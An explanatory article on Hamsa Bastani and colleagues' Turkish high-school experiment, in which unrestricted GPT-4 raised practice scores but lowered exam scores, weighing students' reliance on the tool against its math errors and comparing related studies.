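# Hamsa Bastani's account of why unguarded generative AI harms learning: reliance and errors

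## The experiment and the two explanations for its result

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat program, which many students use for help with schoolwork. One of the first large experiments on whether such help improves or harms learning took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Some students practised mathematics with a chat tool built on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time. They scored much higher on the practice problems than students who had only a textbook and notes, but lower on a later exam taken without any help.

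Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the experiment, is an associate professor of operations, information and decisions at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. She builds algorithms that help people make decisions, such as which travellers to screen for COVID-19 at a border, and studies how people respond to the algorithms they use. Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the same university, and Alp Sungu, another Wharton professor, contributed equally to the study. The other three authors are Haosen Ge, a data scientist at Wharton; Özge Kabakcı, a mathematics teacher who once chaired the Turkish school's mathematics department and who led the writing of the session materials; and Rei Mariman, an independent researcher.

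The project began after teachers complained that students were copying homework answers, Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. The teachers feared that students would not build the skills the homework was for. In the July 2024 working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues raised the broader worry that people who use a fallible AI need enough skill to catch its mistakes, but may never gain that skill if the AI does the tasks they would have learned from. They compared this to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. The journal PNAS published a revised version in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with the same headline percentages.

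### How the experiment worked

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the semester, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics for its grade. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Students then practised on four or five problems, and this was the only part of the session that differed between the groups. Finally, they took a closed-book exam of about four problems, without laptops or notes.

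Students in the Control group practised with their course notes and textbook and had no devices. Students in the GPT Base group had the same materials plus a laptop with a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The window used GPT-4, with a prompt that contained the text of the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The GPT Tutor group used an identical chat window, but the prompt also included solutions supplied by teachers and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

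The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, and each class stayed in its group for all four sessions. They had only 52 laptops, enough for two classes at once, so they randomised within the limits of the timetable. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have differed only by chance at the start. The main analysis excluded honours classes, which are not filled at random, and students who had not completed a background survey. That left 839 students: 320 in the Control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor.

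A teacher and a staff member watched each session to keep students off other websites. Graduate students from outside the school marked the papers against a fixed rubric, so that a teacher's expectations of a student could not affect the marks. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the student's final grade, so students had reason to take the exam seriously and to want correct answers on the practice sheet, whether or not they had worked them out.

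For every exam problem, the teachers included a practice problem that drew on very similar concepts, and the study's later claims about causes depend heavily on this pairing. In a tenth-grade session on combinations, for instance, students practised by counting the five-person groups, with at least one boy, that can be formed from six girls and five boys. An easy way is to count all the groups of five (462) and subtract those made up only of girls (6), which leaves 456. On the exam they had to count the four-person medical crews, with at least one nurse, that can be formed from four doctors and five nurses. The same method gives 126 minus 1, or 125. A student who had understood the practice problem therefore had nearly everything the exam problem required, but only writing down "456" was no help.

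Some matches look less close. The fourth practice problem in that session depends on a symmetry, since the number of ways to choose 5 students from a class equals the number of ways to choose 11 only if the class has 16 students. The fourth exam problem is about pairing chess players from three schools. If the teachers meant these two problems to match, they share a topic more than a method. Still, the pairing of practice and exam problems lets researchers take a practice problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong and see how students did on the matching exam problem.

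### What the scores showed

Bastani and colleagues scaled every mark from 0 to 1. They then estimated the difference between each AI group's average and the Control group's, adjusting for students' grades in the previous year and for differences between sessions, grade levels, teachers and graders.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base compared with Control | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
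| GPT Tutor compared with Control | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no detectable difference) |

The percentages are relative to the Control group's average, so an exam score 17% lower means a drop from about 32 marks in 100 to about 27, not a drop of 17 marks. The material was hard for everybody. Exam scores also varied widely within the Control group, and the drop was about a fifth of their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

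Any such estimate depends partly on chance, and its standard error measures how much it would be likely to vary with a different draw of classes. As a rule of thumb, the true effect plausibly lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The standard error for the GPT Base exam loss is 0.022, so the plausible range is a loss of about 0.01 to 0.10. Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero if there were no true effect, where "rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time. The GPT Base exam loss is statistically significant. For GPT Tutor, the exam difference was −0.004 with a standard error of 0.013, so the experiment did not detect harm, but the true effect could still be a small loss or a small gain.

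The direction of the GPT Base effect is more certain than its size. Before collecting their data, the authors pre-registered their analysis, putting a plan on public record so that they could not later pick whichever method gave the most striking answer. They planned to compare the groups' averages without the adjustments. By that method, GPT Base students scored 0.035 lower on the exam, about two thirds of the authors' preferred estimate. The result is still statistically significant, but the simple test appears to treat every student's paper as independent evidence, even though classmates share a teacher and a group. Other checks gave larger losses than the preferred estimate, at 0.064 with the honours classes included and 0.069 with the students who had skipped the survey. Together, these results suggest that GPT Base lowered students' scores by roughly three to seven marks in 100, with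 the preferred estimate in the middle.

Students in five class sessions never received the AI tool, in one case because the laptops came late. The researchers kept those classes in their assigned groups for the main analysis, and the exam results were the same when they dropped the sessions. Absence rates did not differ detectably between the groups.

Students did not notice the effect. In surveys after each exam, the GPT Base group did not report learning less or doing worse than the Control group reported. The GPT Tutor group believed they had done better on the exam, although they had not. Sungu had also expected GPT Tutor students to outperform the Control group, according to Sungu's comments in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse*.

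### Errors or reliance

Students who had just practised with a capable assistant did worse than students who had practised with a textbook. The laptops themselves are an unlikely cause, since the GPT Tutor group also had them and showed no comparable loss. Bastani and colleagues consider two explanations.

One explanation is that students learned incorrect math from GPT-4. In 2023 it was unreliable at math, and when the researchers tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it gave a correct answer only about half the time. A student who studied a faulty solution might have learned a faulty method and then used it on the exam.

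The other explanation is reliance. Students asked GPT Base for answers, copied them and skipped the work that would have taught them the method. Bastani and her coauthors describe this as using GPT Base as a "crutch". On this account, copying harms learning whether or not the answer is right. A student who copies the correct answer, 456, gets no more practice at counting groups than one who copies a wrong number.

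The paired problems make it possible to distinguish the two explanations. If errors misled students, GPT Base students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice partners GPT-4 often solved wrongly, and they should have lost little or nothing where its solutions were sound. If students were copying, they should have done worse on both kinds of problem, with no strong link to GPT-4's accuracy. Both processes can occur in the same classroom, even in the same student, but copying can make a student less likely to be misled by errors, because a wrong method only misleads a student who reads it closely enough to learn it, and a student who is copying may not read it at all.

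Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor cannot show whether students' reliance on GPT-4 or its errors caused the harm, because the researchers designed GPT Tutor to reduce both. They gave GPT-4 the correct solutions, which made mistakes rare, and instructed it not to hand over answers, which made copying hard. Either change could explain why the exam loss nearly disappeared in that group. The researchers therefore examined the pattern of GPT-4's errors across the paired problems and the messages students had typed, and concluded that reliance was the main way GPT Base impeded learning.

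The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, gave the two explanations more equal weight in its account of the working paper. After giving the crutch explanation, it added that ChatGPT's errors "also may have been a contributing factor" and cited the error rates. The researchers had measured those rates to test this natural guess, but the article does not mention the test or its result.

### How far the result reaches

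The experiment covered only one school and one subject. The students were probably not typical even of Turkey: 77% of those in the main sample had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had private tutoring. A student with a tutor has another chance to learn what a practice session failed to teach, though the study found no clear sign that the exam loss was smaller for such students. Students can also copy the answer to a mathematics problem in one line. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports as a limitation that AI might affect learning differently in subjects such as writing, which lack clear criteria for a right answer.

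The exam came straight after the practice, within the same 90 minutes, so it measured only what students could do on their own that day. The result leaves open whether the GPT Base group caught up before the end of the year, or whether a habit of copying would have put them further behind over many months. Sungu told Dolan that much more work is needed on long-term learning.

The experiment took place in autumn 2023, when chatbots were still a novelty, and students who have since grown up with them may use them differently. The models have also become far more accurate at mathematics, which would have removed much of the problem by now if GPT-4's mistakes had caused the exam loss. But if reliance caused it, a more accurate model would still give students answers to copy, and they would have even less reason to check them because there would be fewer mistakes.

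## How often GPT-4 was wrong, and whether its errors misled students

Bastani and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 got each practice problem wrong so they could test whether its mistakes had misled students. They used the most common opening message from the GPT Base group, "What is the answer?", which made up 31% of students' first messages. Because GPT-4 often gave different replies to the same question, they sent this message to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, starting a new conversation each time. They then sorted the 570 replies by hand.

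Bastani and her coauthors counted a GPT-4 reply as an arithmetic error if its steps were right but a calculation went wrong, and as a logical error if some or all of its steps were wrong. Take the problem of choosing five people from six girls and five boys, with at least one boy. Subtracting the 6 all-girl groups from the 462 possible groups gives 456, so an answer of 454 by this method is an arithmetic error. Picking one of the five boys and then any four of the other ten people gives 1,050, which is a logical error because this method counts every group with two or more boys more than once.

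GPT Base was right 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its replies and arithmetic errors in 8% (the total is 101% because of rounding). So about five in six of its wrong answers used a faulty method, which could hurt a student on an exam problem that needed the same method. The error rates also varied widely between problems. The test depends on that variation because it compares problems where GPT-4 was more accurate with problems where it was less accurate.

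These rates do not record what students saw, because each student got a separate reply, often to a differently worded message, and could ask again. The researchers had saved GPT-4's replies to students, so in principle they could have marked those and seen who received a wrong solution. But the replies a student gets depend partly on what the student types, and weaker students may type different things. Asking GPT-4 the same question about every problem avoids that difficulty, but the resulting rates are noisy. With only ten replies per problem, a problem that GPT-4 gets wrong half the time could easily show an error rate of 30% or 70%.

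### How the regression works

Bastani and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors at once relate to an outcome. The regression behind their main results estimates a single gap between the GPT Base group and the Control group. Here they let that gap vary with GPT-4's error rate on each practice problem. For each exam problem, they used the error rate on the paired practice problem.

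The regression also includes the error rates on their own, for all students, since the problems that GPT-4 gets wrong may be harder or easier than the rest even for a student with a textbook. Write L for the logical error rate and A for the arithmetic error rate, each between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the adjustments for previous grades, session, grade level, teacher and grader, a student's expected mark on a problem is:

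baseline + c₁L + c₂A + Base × (b₀ + b₁L + b₂A) + Tutor × (t₀ + t₁L + t₂A)

"Base" is 1 for a student in the GPT Base group and 0 for anyone else, and "Tutor" works the same way for the GPT Tutor group. For a Control student both brackets disappear. The bracket after "Base" is therefore the whole difference that GPT Base makes on a given problem. In it, b₀ is the difference if GPT-4 never makes a mistake, while b₁ and b₂ measure how much the difference changes as an error rate goes from 0 to 1. The working paper gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

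| Part of the GPT Base difference | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| If GPT-4 made no errors (b₀) | +0.362 (0.032) | −0.035 (0.027) |
| Change if every reply had a logical error (b₁) | −0.448 (0.036) | −0.029 (0.040) |
| Change if every reply had an arithmetic error (b₂) | −0.492 (0.117) | −0.099 (0.056) |

The paper does not add these pieces back together, but anyone can do so from the published coefficients. With the average error rates of 0.42 and 0.08, the differences come to:

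Practice: 0.362 − 0.448 × 0.42 − 0.492 × 0.08 ≈ 0.134

Exam: −0.035 − 0.029 × 0.42 − 0.099 × 0.08 ≈ −0.055

These are almost the same as the measured gain of 0.137 and loss of 0.054. The match makes it possible to split each difference into a part associated with errors and a part that is not, but it is not extra evidence, because both regressions use the same marks.

Without GPT-4's errors, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about as much as GPT Tutor did. The errors reduced that gain by more than 60%. On a problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, GPT Base students would have scored about 0.09 below the Control group. Many students evidently handed in GPT-4's wrong answers.

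For the exam, about 0.035 of the 0.055 loss remains when both error rates are zero, and the other 0.020 is associated with errors. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly two thirds of the harm would have occurred even if GPT-4 had made no errors. But the exam estimates are much less certain than the practice ones.

### Whether the errors carried over to the exam

Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4's logical errors sharply lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores on the paired exam problems. They take this as a sign that students copied the solutions, including the errors, without absorbing them.

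The true exam coefficient for logical errors plausibly lies within two standard errors of the estimate, between −0.109 and +0.051. Even −0.109 is only about a quarter of the practice coefficient, so most of the damage in practice did not carry over to the exam. But the total exam loss was only about 0.054, and a coefficient of −0.109 would explain most of it, since logical errors at their average rate would then have lowered exam scores by 0.046.

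The loss predicted for an error-free GPT Base is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.089 to a gain of 0.019. Because it is not statistically significant, this regression alone cannot show that a perfectly accurate GPT Base would have harmed anyone. The exam coefficient for arithmetic errors is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It also fits poorly with the idea that students learned wrong methods, because a reply with an arithmetic error still contains the right method. In any case, such errors were rare enough that they account for less than 0.01 of the loss.

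The true uncertainty is probably larger still. Noise in a measured error rate usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, which could hide a real effect. There were also few exam problems, with four per exam, or about 48 across the three grades and four sessions. The standard errors account for similarities among students in the same class, but not for chance in which problems the teachers wrote.

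The GPT Tutor group provides a check that the authors do not discuss. GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes, so GPT Base's error rates should not have affected these students' exam scores. Yet the coefficient for logical errors in this group is −0.086, three times the one for GPT Base, and the coefficient for arithmetic errors is +0.095. Both have a standard error of 0.044, so they are about two standard errors from zero. These students never saw GPT Base's errors, so they cannot have learned faulty methods from them. Either these results are due to chance, or the error rates partly reflect something else about the problems, such as their topic.

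The Control group's marks also suggest that the pairing of practice and exam problems was imperfect. These students did worse on the practice problems that GPT-4 often got logically wrong, as one would expect if the same problems were hard for both. But on the exam they did better on the problems paired with those, by 0.178 between the two extremes of GPT-4's logical error rate. So the practice problems GPT-4 often got wrong did not have especially hard partners on the exam.

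These points make the exam test weaker than the working paper implies, but they don't make GPT-4's errors a more likely explanation for the harm. As the error rate rose, exam scores relative to the Control group fell less for GPT Base students, who encountered the logical errors, than for GPT Tutor students, who rarely encountered any. If faulty solutions had been the main problem, we would expect the GPT Base students' scores to fall more.

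### Whether students copied or just trusted the tool

GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, with coefficients of −0.492 and −0.448. Bastani and colleagues conclude from this that students were simply copying answers. High school students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been reading the solutions, they should have caught wrong sums more easily than wrong methods, and the arithmetic errors should have done less damage.

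The two coefficients may differ more than they appear to. The plausible range for arithmetic errors runs from −0.26 to −0.73, so students may have caught a fair number of them. A student could also follow a method carefully and still trust a computer's arithmetic. The authors write in their discussion that students were either unable to detect GPT-4's failures or unwilling to make the effort to check. Those who were unable to detect them may still have been working hard.

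An experiment with planted errors suggests that learners often cannot spot a chatbot's mistakes. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, gave people learning introductory statistics a chatbot programmed to make specific factual mistakes. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. They had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They answered 25 to 30% of the affected practice problems correctly, compared with 60 to 66% for participants whose chatbot made no errors.

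Some of these learners saw no need to check an answer that did not conflict with what they already knew, and others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Failing to notice a mistake is therefore poor evidence of copying. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning, so errors are a realistic explanation for such harm in general, even if they explain the Turkish results poorly. The size of the harm is less certain because their study was quasi-experimental, without the full random assignment of a standard experiment.

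*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 252 learners worked on twelve mathematics problems. They received AI-written feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or they received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the task and reported more confusion, and the researchers suggest that these learners thought harder because they noticed the mistakes. The group with half-wrong feedback, whose error rate was closest to GPT Base's, did not improve significantly.

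A wrong answer can mislead a student who trusts it, but may help one who spots the error. A student who copies an answer without reading it may learn nothing, whether it is right or wrong. GPT-4's error rates alone cannot show which of these responses was most common in the Turkish classrooms.

### Why errors matter even if they were not the main cause

Bastani and colleagues doubt that errors caused most of the exam loss, but errors are central to why they worry about it. People accept that calculators have reduced the need for mental arithmetic. The authors argue that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it covers a much broader range of intellectual skills and is unreliable. It may solve one problem and then get a similar one wrong, so its failures can be hard to predict. Users therefore have to check all its work, which is hard for those who never learned the skill.

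Hamsa Bastani made the same point to Knowledge at Wharton, describing AI as a huge benefit to people who treat it as an assistant and check its outputs. The later experiments support the claim that checking takes knowledge. In the study by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising when feedback was wrong. In the statistics study, people with less prior knowledge had larger drops in practice accuracy when the chatbot erred. Tiffany Li, who led that study, suggests introducing chatbots later in a course, once students know the basics. Chatbot design may also help. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026) found that learners caught more logical errors when the chatbot's replies were less wordy.

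The authors' comparison with autopilot suggests that this concern would remain even if the tool failed much less than half the time. A student who never learned to count combinations could not tell when a chatbot got such a problem wrong, even if it did so only one time in a hundred.

### How far the error rate is out of date

Good AI models are no longer right only 51% of the time. In May and June 2025, Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The model drafted messages to pupils who had got a mathematics question wrong, and human tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before it went out. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%.

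That figure is not directly comparable with GPT Base's. The tutors checked for errors only in the 926 drafts that they had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any mistake in a draft they had approved. Many of the messages were also guiding questions, which leave less room for error than a full solution. The model also received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, whereas GPT Base had only the problem. Such information can make a large difference even to an old model. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) found errors in only about 7% of the 2,389 feedback messages that GPT-4 wrote when it had the correct answers to a university statistics exam.

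Tests on Korea's university entrance exam give a better idea of what current models can do unaided. Several of the Turkish problems also came from university entrance exams. In November 2026, a Korea Times reporter tried the new Korean exam on several chatbots. According to Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Claude Opus 5.5, a paid Anthropic model, answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT got 32 right. Settings and tool use differed, so this was not a controlled comparison.

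A more careful test of the previous year's exam also found that results depended on the set-up. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, transcribed the questions within two hours of their release, so that no model could have trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 82.6 and 100 points, depending on how much reasoning the researchers had it do before answering. Even the best models are not perfectly consistent. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The top model scored 92.4%.

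A student using a strong model today would meet few of the errors that GPT Base made, so faulty solutions could do little harm. A student using a free chatbot might still meet quite a few on hard problems. The Turkish regression gives a rough forecast of how students would do with a GPT Base that never made mistakes. They would score 0.362 higher than the Control group in practice and 0.035 lower on the exam, or about 29 marks out of 100 compared with the Control group's 32. The forecast has the wide margin of error described above, and it assumes that students would use an accurate tool in the same way as an inaccurate one. They might copy from it more, or learn more from it because its explanations would be worth reading.

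## What students' messages show about reliance

GPT-4's error rates give only indirect evidence of how students used GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues had also saved every message students typed, so they could check what the students had asked for.

### How the researchers sorted the messages

The researchers started with the first message each student sent on each problem, so that students who sent many messages would not count for more than those who sent few. A program called Sentence-BERT turned each message into a vector, a list of numbers, giving similar vectors to messages with similar meanings. Another program then grouped messages with similar vectors into clusters. The researchers did this separately for each practice problem and got 394 clusters.

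Many clusters contained similar requests about different problems, so the researchers grouped the three most typical messages from each cluster again, which left 29 larger clusters. They read the messages and labelled each cluster by hand as one of four types: pasting the text of the question, asking for the answer ("give me the answer"), asking for help ("help me solve this") or offering an answer ("the answer is 456"). Bastani and her coauthors call a message superficial if it only repeats the question or asks for the answer.

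The working paper lists the three most common types of opening for each group in each session. A dash means that a type was not among those three.

| First messages | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base: pasted the question | 38% | 33% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT Base: asked for the answer | 29% | 35% | 25% | 36% |
| GPT Base: asked for help | 8% | 10% | 15% | 9% |
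| GPT Tutor: pasted the question | 31% | 19% | 19% | 13% |
| GPT Tutor: asked for the answer | 6% | – | – | – |
| GPT Tutor: asked for help | – | 37% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT Tutor: offered an answer | 27% | 8% | 15% | 24% |

In every session, between half and two thirds of students' opening messages to GPT Base were superficial. Sungu told Dolan that students tend to use ordinary AI tools as an "answer machine".

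GPT Tutor students rarely opened by asking for the answer, even in the first session, perhaps because they found out on the first problem that GPT Tutor would refuse. The share who opened with their own answer was slightly lower in session 4 than in session 1. The clearer trend is that fewer students pasted the question. The authors write that these students learned to interact more substantively over time, and that by session 4 they most often attempted an answer themselves.

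The researchers then labelled all the messages, including later ones. They treated everything a student typed in one session as a conversation, and classed it as superficial if it contained at least one superficial message. By this rule, only a small fraction of GPT Base conversations were non-superficial in any session. They conclude that the vast majority of students used GPT Base to get solutions.

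This strict rule makes the students look more alike than they were. In session 4, 38% of GPT Base openings were not classed as superficial. If every student had mixed the types at random, only about 2% would have had no superficial opening across four problems (0.38⁴ ≈ 0.02). The comparison between the two tools is more reliable, because a much larger share of GPT Tutor students' conversations were non-superficial even though these students sent more messages per problem and so had more chances to break the rule. That share never exceeded half.

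The number of messages per problem also rose over the sessions with GPT Tutor. The researchers take the lower number with GPT Base as a sign that it simply gave students solutions, leaving them little to ask. But a tool that gives one hint at a time needs more messages anyway. Students using GPT Tutor also spent about two minutes longer on the platform per session than those using GPT Base, who averaged 15.5 minutes. The researchers measured this time from a student's first message to the last, so it leaves out any work before or after the chat.

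### Whether students who asked for answers were copying

A student who pastes in a question may want more than the answer. ChatGPT users normally have to paste in a problem before they can discuss it, so some students may have done so out of habit, although GPT Base already had the text. Without the pasted questions, the share of openings that plainly asked for an answer falls to between 25% and 36%.

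The labels can also count a request for the answer as a request for help. The working paper gives "can u solve this question" as an example of asking for help, though it hardly differs from asking for the answer. GPT Base would usually have replied to any of these messages with a full solution. The messages do not show whether the student then studied that solution, which is what matters for learning.

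The GPT Tutor figures are also hard to interpret. The working paper labels the help requests in sessions 2 to 4 "template" without explaining the label, and gives a single wording for them, "can you help me figure out how to solve this problem?" This type of message was not among the top three in session 1 but was the most common in session 2, which would be odd if so many students had thought of the same sentence independently. Perhaps the chat window or a teacher suggested it. If so, up to 37% of openings in a session might reflect the suggestion more than a thoughtful approach to learning. Messages offering an answer are ambiguous too, because GPT Tutor would confirm a correct one, so students could use it to check guesses.

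A more serious gap is that the working paper does not link each student's messages to their exam score, so it does not show that the students who asked for the most answers were harmed the most. In the 2024 abstract, Bastani and colleagues wrote that students try to use GPT-4 as a crutch and, "when successful", perform worse on their own. In the revised abstract, they wrote only that students "subsequently perform worse".

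Such a link would be hard to interpret, since students who find mathematics difficult may both ask for more answers and do worse on exams. The closest comparison in the working paper is between students with below-median and above-median grades. The weaker students gained more from GPT Base during practice (0.178 against 0.101), as expected if the tool did more of their work, but their exam loss was no larger (0.042 against 0.068). The difference in exam loss could easily be due to chance, and weaker students also had fewer marks to lose.

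### What students thought they had learned

In the surveys after each exam, GPT Base students rated their learning about 0.08 standard deviations lower than the Control group did, and their exam performance about 0.02 lower. Neither difference is statistically significant. Their actual exam scores were about 0.2 standard deviations lower, so they seem not to have noticed most of the loss, though the survey is too imprecise to rule out that they felt they had done slightly worse.

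GPT Tutor students overrated their exam performance by 0.13 standard deviations compared with the Control group and found the practice session more useful. GPT Base students said they would give up 2.2 more minutes of exam time to have AI than the Control group would, and GPT Tutor students said they would give up 3.7 more.

These answers do not show whether reliance or errors caused the loss, since a student who had learned a wrong method might feel as confident as one who had copied. But they may help explain why GPT Base students kept asking for answers through all four sessions, because students who do not notice a loss have little reason to change how they practise.

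### A chess experiment with few errors

A later experiment makes it easier to separate reliance from errors. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Stefanos Poulidis, a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, trained more than 200 chess-club students for 12 weeks. They reported the results in October 2025 in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*.

The students played against a chess engine set to their level, in an app described on the project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. At critical moments, the app alerted every student that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. The researchers gave one randomly chosen group a single extra feature, a button that revealed the best move at any time.

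Students with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, while those without it improved by 64%. Tests weeks later still showed a gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Chess engines play far better than any human, and the moves they recommend are almost always sound, so students were very unlikely to learn bad chess by following them. The app's explanations may have been less reliable than its moves, but both groups received explanations. Errors are therefore very unlikely to have caused the gap.

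The students with the button played better during training, just as the GPT Base students had done better in practice. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis explains that the harm came from asking for help in positions that were hard but within the student's ability. Asking for help in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea that students learn by struggling with problems they can just about solve, and that the button let them skip the struggle.

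The researchers call this range of difficulty the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer (2026) questions the label, because Vygotsky was writing about learning with other people's help, but the result does not depend on the name.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer games would alone have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, leaving a little over half of the gap.

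Both groups had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether the button was worse than no AI. The comparison is closer to the one between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, except that both groups here had a reliable source.

### Why knowing about the harm did not stop overuse

The chess students asked for about five moves per game in the first week and eleven by the last. Unlike the Turkish students, they seem to have understood that this reliance harmed their learning. One told the researchers that using the button would not help them win games against humans later. "They knew it wasn't good for them," Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, but they clicked anyway when a position was difficult. Bastani compared an AI tutor to a big jar of cookies in the kitchen, where people mean to take only one.

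Stronger players overused the button as well. Having it harmed students less if they had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, which the researchers took as a sign of motivation, but it still harmed them. Bastani concludes that the system itself has to impose limits, since neither skill nor good intentions are enough. The article suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping the number of requests, though the experiment tested neither.

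In standard economic theory, an extra option such as the button should not make anyone worse off, because people can ignore it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models what happens when resisting temptation takes effort. In its model of a researcher choosing between a short project and a longer, more valuable one, AI can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it. But AI can also lead people to acquire more skill.

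### Asking for answers or for hints

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compared people who used an accurate chatbot in different ways. They recruited 1,222 people online for three short experiments. In the second, participants solved fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so its mistakes can't have mattered much. After eleven problems, they removed GPT-5 without warning and gave participants three more problems.

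On those three problems, people who had used GPT-5 solved 71% and the control group solved 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the first experiment, which had a weaker design, and in the third, on reading comprehension. Some of the harm may therefore come from people giving up sooner, not only from learning less.

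In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the AI mainly to get answers, and 27% to get hints or clarifications. Those who used it for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who used it for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they did not use the AI, solved 89%.

This provides the link between use and test results that the Turkish working paper lacks, but people chose how to use the AI. The groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand, but the answer-seekers may still have cared less about the task, and Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not necessarily causal. Random assignment to the AI lowered scores by six points on average. If that whole loss fell on the 61% who sought answers, they lost about ten points on average. That is close to the twelve-point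 gap between them and the control group, so differences in motivation need not account for much of the gap.

These participants earned the same pay whatever they scored, whereas the Turkish students' marks counted towards their grades, so the students had more reason to keep trying on the exam.

### An experiment in which unrestricted AI helped

Unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use any AI tool and which could use none. All then took a multiple-choice test without help.

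Students who could use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on this test, and the gain was the same on another test a week later. Contractor and Reyes compare this gain with a loss of 0.19 standard deviations in the Turkish experiment. Students with AI also broke the test rules more often, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain.

They argue that the effect of AI depends on how students use it. They had a language model classify the ChatGPT logs and found that 49% of AI users mainly worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, while 32% mainly had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better essays with AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but when they wrote without it a week later, they had almost no advantage over students who never had AI.

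Their test scores are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If how students used AI explained the whole contrast with Turkey, those who had it do the work should have learned less than students without AI. Instead they scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those students on the first test and 0.19 higher a week later, though the second difference is not statistically significant. Students who worked with AI scored 0.44 and 0.29 higher. These estimates are rough because the smaller group had perhaps two dozen students.

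A better explanation may be that AI replaced a different part of the work in each place. In Turkey, GPT Base solved the problems for students, and the exam tested whether they could solve similar ones. At Middlebury, AI mostly saved students time on writing, while the tests covered facts and concepts. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. A student who has ChatGPT draft an essay on carbon capture can use the time saved to read about the topic.

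The students differed too. Those at Middlebury had strong academic records, and the ones with the lowest grades or admissions test scores gained little from AI.

A field study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), summarised by Contractor and Reyes, is closer to the Turkish case. AI raised homework scores but lowered exam performance, and the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. Speed and high marks are only indirect signs of copying, but they link the exam losses to the students most likely to have copied.

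## How GPT Tutor withheld solutions and supplied correct answers

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base only in its system prompt, the instructions that GPT-4 received before each conversation and that students did not see. The guardrails in GPT Tutor's prompt were meant to protect learning, some against reliance and others against errors.

### Two prompts for the same problem

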